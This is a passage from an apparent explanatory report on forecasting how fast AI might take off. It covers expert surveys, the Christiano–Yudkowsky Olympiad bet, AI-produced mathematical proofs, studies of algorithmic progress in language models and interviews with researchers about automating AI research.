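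Forecast dates moved sharply earlier between the two later surveys. In 2022 respondents gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2060. Fourteen months later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. It had moved by only one year in the six years before the 2022 survey. The date for the full automation of all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. Both waiting times shrank by about a third (from 37 years to 24, and from 142 to 93), as if respondents had come to expect progress one and a half times as fast. But their dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of those dates moved later.

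Researchers' opinions about what happens after human-level AI barely changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would dramatically speed up, for instance tenfold, within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty, the latter up from 50% in 2016. Researchers moved their estimate of the arrival date 13 years earlier but did not come to expect a faster take-off. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents were divided on the argument that a feedback loop, with AI doing nearly all research, could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. 33% called the argument likely to be broadly correct and 46% called it unlikely.

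Asterisk magazine's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones about six years later and, in its broadest summary, found them "just right". If so, the later surveys were too pessimistic about many of the same tasks, since the predicted dates for 15 of the 18 that Grace and colleagues compared had moved later. The 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch and fine-tune a language model, both of which were within reach of AI agents by 2026. Their forecasts for unsolved mathematical problems were much less accurate.

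### The same question in different words

Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half fixed numbers of years and asked for the probability at each. The second version produced a waiting time twice as long, although a person with settled beliefs should give matching answers to both. The table shows the 2023 results for five ways of estimating a date.

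| How the 2023 survey arrived at a date | Years until even odds, or until human level |
|---|---|
| Machines better at every task: respondents supply the years | 17 |
| Machines better at every task: respondents supply the probabilities | 34 |
| Machines better at every task: both versions combined | 24 |
| Every occupation fully automatable | 93 |
| Division of past progress in the respondent's own area | 19 |

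The strangest difference is between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet respondents expected machines to reach the second milestone 69 years after the first. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents to the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named one that they expected to be among the last automated, which may have made full automation seem more remote. Only respondents to the task question were told to assume that no major disruption would hold back science.

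If a forecaster takes one of these numbers as "what experts think", the forecast therefore depends partly on how the question was worded. Changes over time are more trustworthy, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same mixture of wordings. Even the wording that produced the later date in 2023 gave an estimate of 34 years, which was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

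## Go and mathematics: expert predictions against results

Most of the milestones in those surveys have not yet been reached. Mathematics allows a better test of expert judgement because forecasters gave probabilities for specific results, and the outcomes are now known. Two people with opposing views of take-off also bet on the same event.

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated take-off in a series of online conversations. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to 2008, when Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky and argued that AI would arrive gradually, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

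Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in each field until its output matched that of humans. On this view, one could estimate the speed of take-off from how long AI took to double its impact, which he guessed would be about a year rather than weeks. The feedback loop could still make this smooth progress very fast, with research speed doubling in perhaps six months and then again in three months.

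Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come before very powerful ones, but he did not agree that a system with 95% of the technology would have close to 95% of the effect. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average but grows if each releases 1.001. He also pointed to chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but have almost none of its impact. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for usefulness, whereas AI developers want useful systems and will adopt anything that makes them more general as soon as it helps.

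### Two readings of AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Go programs had been gaining roughly one amateur rank a year. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs, Crazy Stone, had guessed that beating a top professional might take another ten years.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo showed that a few new ideas on top of existing technology could break a trend. Its components had precursors, but a graph of Go-playing strength would not have predicted it. Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated the jump. He wanted to plot strength against research spending as well as time, because DeepMind had put a large team on a problem that had mostly attracted lone programmers. He admitted he did not know the history in much detail, so his view was closer to a prediction about what the data would show.

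DeepMind's own tests give some idea of how much the hardware mattered. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, Crazy Stone rated about 1,930 running on 32 processors. AlphaGo rated about 2,890 on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips, and 3,140 on a network with over twenty times as much hardware. The extra hardware added 250 points, or about 55 per doubling. At that rate, closing the 960-point gap between Crazy Stone and single-machine AlphaGo would have taken more than 17 doublings, or over 100,000 times as much hardware. Hardware alone clearly doesn't explain the gap, although the comparison is unequal because only AlphaGo used graphics chips.

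That leaves better methods and a larger research effort, which these ratings cannot separate. Christiano's explanation may be right, and it matters for take-off. He argued that by the time AI can automate AI research, companies will have spent so much on it that no newcomer could repeat DeepMind's feat by taking a neglected problem seriously.

### The Olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a bet. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but these might not be settled until very late. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the best school students have nine hours over two days to prove six results.

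In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave a final estimate of 8% for the chance that an AI would win gold at an International Math Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky's estimate was at least 16%. Christiano had started below 4% but raised his estimate after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs, as he later explained on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Some Olympiad problems are nearly mechanical, and an AI would have four chances to get an easy set.

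Other forecasters also expected slow progress. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of the best score on MATH, a test of school competition problems. The best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, but a Google model reached 50% in June 2022. Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 9% chance that models would score as high on MATH as they did by mid-2025, and the specialists gave 21%. Both groups thought Olympiad gold was even less likely.

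| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Relative to Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 0.3 |
| Christiano | 8% | 1 |
| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% | 1.1 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2 |
| A commenter on Christiano's post | 30% | 3.8 |

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the cutoff for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

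### What one surprise can show

The last column of the table gives likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a result favours one forecaster over another. Yudkowsky gave gold a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the ratio is 2. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky at odds of 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano called the gain from gold "1 bit" of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. He added that it would be reasonable to update less, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

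He had also said in advance that gold would raise his probability of a "hard", or very abrupt, take-off from 30% to 50%. This implies that he thought gold about 2.3 times as likely if a hard take-off was coming than if it was not, or roughly 13% against 6%. Gold would therefore have been a surprise in either case.

He wrote that he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, and that is what happened. His rule for choosing the hardest problem usually picked the sixth, which both systems failed to solve in 2025. In 2024 a DeepMind system solved the sixth problem, which only five human contestants managed, but his rule picked the third that year because of the mix of topics, and the system did not solve that one.

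The 2024 system had scored 28 points, one short of gold, although it took up to three days on some problems. A graph would show the score rising by seven points, to 35, and a large cut in the time needed, but the bet depended only on whether a system won gold. The result therefore doesn't show whether progress was abrupt. Yudkowsky would also have won if progress had been smooth but faster than Christiano expected.

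Christiano had warned that the wager would provide little evidence about forecasting by extending trends, since there was almost no trend to extend, or about progress in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving. The wager also gives credit for an accurate forecast whether or not a theory produced it. The commenter who gave 30% earned nearly twice as much credit as Yudkowsky but, when asked for the reasoning, offered only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought.

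The failed forecasts are also not independent. The same general improvement in language models raised both MATH and Olympiad scores, so missing both is closer to one mistake than two. Still, forecasters underestimated the speed of progress, which should make anyone less confident in slow forecasts for similar tasks.

### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

At the start of 2026, specialists still placed AI well below research level. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) reported that in January the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI at about the level of a contest problem. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reported that the Fields Medalist Martin Hairer had told a worried student that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". Hairer had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. A post on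 Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by two computer scientists, agreed but noted that this could change quickly. A few months earlier, the post's writer would have said that AI had yet to prove a new theorem.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for every fixed ε above zero once n is large enough. The model used algebraic number theory to construct sets of points that exceed this limit. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, its ε was about 10^-38, so small that n would need more than 10^37 digits before the extra factor n^ε reached 2. That was still enough to refute the conjecture, and Will Sawin soon raised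 the exponent to about 1.014.

Litt called it the first result by an autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself. But according to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews (2026) reproduced, it was not a radical break. The model combined existing ideas from several subfields and did not invent a new technique.

In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems. The computing needed to find them would have cost about $2,000 at list prices. The model had failed on other major problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, pointed out that models already on sale could solve at least one of the ten when someone asked them to. A sudden run of results may therefore partly reflect people trying harder problems, and AI may have been able to find a proof before anyone asked it to.

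Spending rose too. According to the Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak (2026), OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that its model solved in September. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for such problems after hearing that Anthropic had already solved one.

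On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. Solutions took about three hours of computing on average. The model succeeded on about 9% of the problems.

One of the 372 was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard. No fast algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She said the model replaced the error-correcting codes that specialists had relied on with a completely new one, which it built recursively and combined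 with a test for noise. Her description is hard to reconcile with the view, common only months earlier, that language models merely recombine known ideas.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from a well-understood set, these points all lie on a single line. The October release had already proved a weaker version, which keeps the zeros out of a strip some distance from that line. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he chose the general direction and Claude developed much of the argument, far surpassing him by the end. The Oxford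 mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had never expected to see even the October result in his lifetime, told Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, 2026) that November's was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

These events bear on a disagreement with Yudkowsky that Christiano raised in 2021 but could not turn into a bet. Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks, and he thought Yudkowsky's view implied a rapid jump from much worse than humans to much better. In mathematics, AI went from the level of the best school students to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months, which looks more like Yudkowsky's view. But weaker results came before each stronger one, as Christiano had predicted, and mathematics was the kind of neglected field in which he thought rapid progress was possible. Neither man said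 how many months would count as slow, so both can claim that the outcome supports their view.

OpenAI announced one major result in May, ten in August and 372 in October, but the number of attempts and the money spent on them also changed. Without a success rate on a fixed set of problems, these counts of solved problems don't establish a trend.

### How specialists saw the pace

Specialists saw the October release as a break with everything before it. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades. He also noted that none of the results brought the field closer to settling its central question, whether P equals NP. Aaronson called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history, and thought that everyone who cared about solving precisely stated problems was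 now in Moshkovitz's position.

Opinion had been more divided in July, when Understanding AI interviewed more than twenty mathematicians at a conference for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic about their own work and seemed to expect AI to complement them. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was joining OpenAI's safety team, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at professional mathematics very soon.

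Younger mathematicians were more pessimistic. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October, and almost all answered before the October release. Of the respondents, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Only 9% said it had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*.

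Brandenberger and colleagues asked about careers, so the 69.9% is not a forecast of AI progress. A student might plan to leave because universities could cut funding, or because working with AI is less enjoyable. The researchers recruited respondents through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and called the result an informal temperature check. Several respondents wrote that the future had become nearly impossible to predict. The survey is good evidence that people close to the work felt a sudden change, but it does not measure how large the change was.

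The earlier judgements by Litt and Hairer may have been accurate about the models they had seen, but the judgements were out of date within months. Forecasters who interview experts should therefore record which models the experts have used, and treat "AI cannot yet do this" as a claim that is likely to be out of date soon.

### Why checkable answers matter

A computer can check the answers in mathematics, an advantage that most research lacks. In Lean, the proof assistant behind many of these results, a person or a model writes a theorem and every step of its proof as code. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions and from earlier results. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines, yet the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it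 in a day.

Developers can use such a checker to train models, by rewarding every proof that passes without paying anyone to mark it. The checker can also discard failed proofs automatically. In October OpenAI's model tried about eleven problems for each one it solved. That rate is excellent when a computer can discard the failures, but it would be poor if each failure required an expensive test.

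If an AI proposes new training methods, one in eleven of which works, and testing each one takes a week on all of a company's chips, the company will find a working method about every eleven weeks, however fast the AI writes proposals. Testing on a small model takes less compute and can ease this bottleneck, but it would undervalue advances that, like the transformer, help mainly at large scale. Results in mathematics are more informative about the parts of AI research that have quick automatic tests, such as making a program run faster without changing its output.

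In addition, Erdős and Riemann had already posed the mathematical questions, and decades of failed attempts had shown that the problems were worth solving. AI researchers have to decide what to try next, and they can't use a proof checker to find out whether they chose well.

Even in mathematics, checking isn't fully automatic. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that experts still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed the match. For Navier–Stokes, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge-led team found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper, although the team's leader thought the Lean version did solve the problem. Some simple facts are also hard to formalise. Fortnow and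 Gasarch (2026), in *Complexity and Lean*, give the example of proving that a few elementary operations on bit strings run in a reasonable time. A written proof would skip this as obvious, but it is very complicated to express in Lean.

AI research could move faster than mathematics in one respect. Mathematicians want to understand a proof, not just know that it is correct, and nobody yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An AI company can adopt a better training method as soon as it tests well, even if nobody can explain why it works.

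## Whether language models improved steadily or in a few large steps

Algorithmic progress, such as better training methods, lets developers reach the same result with less computing. A forecaster can treat the average rate of past progress as fairly dependable if it came from many small improvements, but that average is a poor guide to any particular year if most of the gains came from two or three big ideas.

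### Measuring a better method

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes calculating it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69.

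For any one method, loss falls along a smooth curve as the computing used for training rises. A better method shifts the curve, so that a model reaches the same loss with less computing. If the old method needs 1,000 units of computing to reach some loss and the new one needs 250, the efficiency gain is 4. A developer who uses all 1,000 units on the new method gets a model that the old method would have needed 4,000 units to produce. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the efficiency gain multiplied by the computing actually used, here 4,000 units, "effective compute".

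### The smooth picture, 2013 to 2024

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) was an early attempt to measure such gains across several fields. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it to help answer Yudkowsky's question about the returns to reinvested ability. It covered programs for logic puzzles, chess and Go, physics simulation, factoring, mixed integer programming (a type of optimisation), and some machine learning. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware. The improvements tended to be small and formed a fairly smooth curve over periods of years.

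The sample favoured fast-moving fields. AI Impacts notes that mixed integer programming attracted attention because its performance had improved so much, and that other optimisation problems had improved less consistently. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) repeated Grace's warning that the estimates were "optimistic" for similar reasons. They studied image recognition, where the computing needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

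The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted curves to the published results of hundreds of models and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, a result that takes 1,000 units of computing today would take about 100 units 28 months from now. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the figure after 28 months could be between 13 and 257 units.

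Other estimates agree closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a fourfold gain each year, or a halving time of 6 months. It also lists a study of open-model prices that implies a halving time of 7½ months.

Agreement of this kind is less reassuring than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement computing doesn't explain, much as economists estimate productivity growth. If they misjudge the effect of computing, their estimate of algorithmic progress will be wrong too. One critic argues that correcting for the link between the size of a training run and its measured efficiency could reduce the estimated gain from algorithms by a factor of about ten.

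### Removing innovations one at a time

The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. Rather than fitting curves to published results, they took a small modern language model, swapped individual components for older ones, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

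Most components made little difference. Better normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range) and better optimisers (the rules for adjusting a network during training) each improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2, and different learning-rate schedules had almost no effect. All the tested changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would give a factor of 21.7. Adding published estimates for innovations that couldn't be tested brought the total to about 76, leaving a 290-fold gap.

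Larger models accounted for most of the gap. The transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They then compared a modern transformer with one that lacked several later refinements, and the modern version was better by about the same factor at every size.

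The second change that mattered more at large scale was a rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any increase in computing for larger models. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" paper showed that they should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The table shows the gains Gundlach and colleagues calculated for the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each change's share of the total is calculated using logarithms.

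| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small innovations could account for the rest. Even if all of that remainder came from small improvements, the two large changes would make up about 72% of the whole.

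The figure of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers extended curves that begin at about 10^16 arithmetic operations to training runs a million times larger. When they varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. A bigger worry is that engineers have spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The figure of 3.7 also depends on developers having followed the 2020 rule, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

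At about 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years. Grace found something similar in older fields. The much faster rate in later estimates seems to apply to developers whose budgets were growing.

### How one step can look like steady growth

A single invention can produce a smooth curve if developers adopt it at different times. Suppose one change makes training 16 times as efficient, which is four doublings, and a quarter of developers adopt it in each of four years. The average gain across developers then rises by one doubling a year. This growth stops after the fourth year because every developer has adopted the change, but someone extrapolating from the average may forecast another doubling in the fifth.

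Growing budgets can produce the same pattern even if everyone adopts the invention on the first day. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that keeps training the same design, a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. Its efficiency gain over the LSTM grows by 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. After ten years, the comparison with the LSTM would show a further 130-fold improvement in algorithms, even though the design hadn't changed.

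A company that buys the extra computing does get a much better model than it would with an LSTM. But those gains came from the invention and the computing together, so a forecast that credits them to a steady flow of new ideas will be wrong if such inventions stop or computing stops growing.

### Evidence for many small improvements

Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, where small refinements may have mattered more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. They started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the modest gain from recipes fits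 Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later refinements added little.

The data gains came from broader collections of web pages and better filtering. In 2019 the standard public collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 the best collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained separate programs to pick out the text that would help a model most. Patel and Han caution that filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of model research, because much of that research went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

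The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a clearer case of gradual progress. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. On average, each improvement made training about 4% faster. Each 1% gain took around 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

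The model in the contest never gets bigger, so growing scale can't explain the 33-fold speed-up. This gain doesn't contradict the much smaller figure from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, because contestants can tune everything to one task and they count minutes rather than arithmetic operations. The contest shows that small improvements can add up quickly when each test takes minutes.

### OpenAI's loss record

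The studies above rely on public models or small experiments. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The probability a model typically gives to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47% across these three models.

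In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each equal cut in loss requires multiplying computing power by a larger factor than the last.

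OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though it adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Because this explanation groups research with computing, it doesn't show whether methods improved or training runs got bigger. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one.

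The figure of 7.1 also depends on the years chosen for comparison. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released about a year apart at most, so it fell at least half as fast then as in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 almost three years later, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training. The record looks more like two steep falls separated by a long plateau than a straight line, and part of the 2026 fall may reflect OpenAI's return to a neglected stage of training.

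Part of the break could also be an artefact. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokens are longer on average and so harder to predict, which would have hidden some of the progress made after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve comes from the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The sample of code is also small. Microsoft then reported a loss of 0.819 for one of its own models on the same sample with the same tokens, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least the lower values are not peculiar to OpenAI's models.

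The most serious limitation is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and by explaining why loss alone would make a poor safety limit. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

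| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The large gains from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. These gains hardly show up in the loss. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI dates an acceleration in test scores to the arrival of reasoning models trained this way, in the middle of the plateau in OpenAI's loss. Overall progress may therefore have been steadier than progress in either stage of training, because developers moved their effort to whichever stage was producing gains.

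### What each pattern would mean for take-off

An AI workforce would have its clearest advantage if progress came mostly from small improvements. Thousands of AI researchers could test thousands of changes at once, and the many failures would matter less than they do to a volunteer with 16 hours to spare. Work on data seems to suit this approach, because automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in data by training models on different selections and comparing the results, a point Patel and Han cite from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. But the gains would probably overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, where changes that should have multiplied to a combined gain of 21.7 times gave only 7.9.

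If the gains from new algorithms depend on scale, a take-off with a fixed supply of chips would be slower, because r, the return on software research, would be lower than past data suggest. New methods would also be harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who tested it only on a small model might well discard it.

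Davidson still thinks the effect on take-off is small, because AI companies probably compare each new method with one from a few months earlier rather than with an LSTM. At the growth rates in Gundlach and colleagues' example, rising budgets inflate the measured gain about 130-fold over ten years but by only 13% over three months. If companies measure progress over such short periods, their internal estimates contain little of the error that affects the historical ones. Davidson is guessing about what companies do, though, and asks them to publish the data that would settle it. The public estimates of r come from long histories, so the objection still applies to them.

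Rare ideas would make a take-off hard to time. Two large changes from 2012 to 2023 average out to one every five and a half years. If AI made research ten times as fast and such ideas arrived ten times as often, the average wait would fall to under seven months. But if they arrived at random, there would still be about a one in six chance of a whole year without one, and that bad luck could be mistaken for the end of the take-off.

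Pachocki thinks AI could find the ideas themselves. He argues that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

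## Interviews with researchers about automating AI research

Pachocki directs research at one company, but three groups have asked a wider range of researchers how much of their work AI could take over, and what would limit progress if it did. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. Jared Leibowich and two colleagues (2025) interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

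| Study | Interviews | How the interviewers found people | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 8, published August 2024 | Publications, existing contacts, referrals | Daily work, and what AI will automate within five years |
| Forethought | 5, in March 2024 | The interviewers' own professional networks | How fast progress would be if AI did all the research |
| Field and colleagues | 25, in August and September 2025 | Publications (7), conference workshops (8), contacts and referrals (10) | Whether automated research would feed on itself, and the risks |

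### What fills a researcher's day

The strongest evidence in these interviews is about work that people had already done. All eight of Owen's participants described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Six said that planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important, but their descriptions suggest that these take little time. One participant had spent at least a month programming variants of sparse attention, which reduces the computation transformers need by letting each token draw on only some of the others. The same person tracked training jobs in a painstakingly maintained spreadsheet.

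Most of the researchers stressed that their forecasts were much less certain. All eight expected that, over the next five years, AI would mainly automate coding and debugging rather than creating hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed about how far this would go. Two expected AI agents to carry out whole experiments from a description in plain language, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help.

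Owen also showed the researchers two test tasks, one of which was to add sparse attention to an existing model. Six thought that AI able to solve such tasks would automate a significant part of AI research, perhaps half of researchers' working hours. One estimated that automating the sparse attention task would save 60% of their time, while another estimated it would save hours or days in a project of several months. Even if AI did half the hours of work instantly, a project would go at most twice as fast.

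### If AI did all the work

Forethought asked a more speculative question. Participants imagined that 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, did all the work at their company. Research labour would rise 900-fold, while computing for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. They then estimated how long a given amount of normal progress would take. Dividing the normal time by their answers gives these progress speed-ups, compared with a world without the AI workforce:

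| Participant | 3–5 years of normal progress | 10 years | 30–60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 1.5× | 2–2.5× | 3× |
| Researcher 2 | 3.3× | | |
| Researcher 3 | | | 20× |
| Researcher 4 | 10× | 2.5–3.3× | |
| Researcher 5 | 3× | 5–10× | |

Researchers 4 and 5 disagreed about how fast AI progress would be and whether it would slow down or speed up over time. Five people's guesses are not enough evidence to tell which of them is right. Researcher 4 expected three years' worth of progress in under four months and ten years' worth in three or four years. The last seven years' worth would therefore take about three years, only about twice as fast as normal. Researcher 5 expected progress to speed up, with the first three years' worth taking a year and the next seven taking at most another year.

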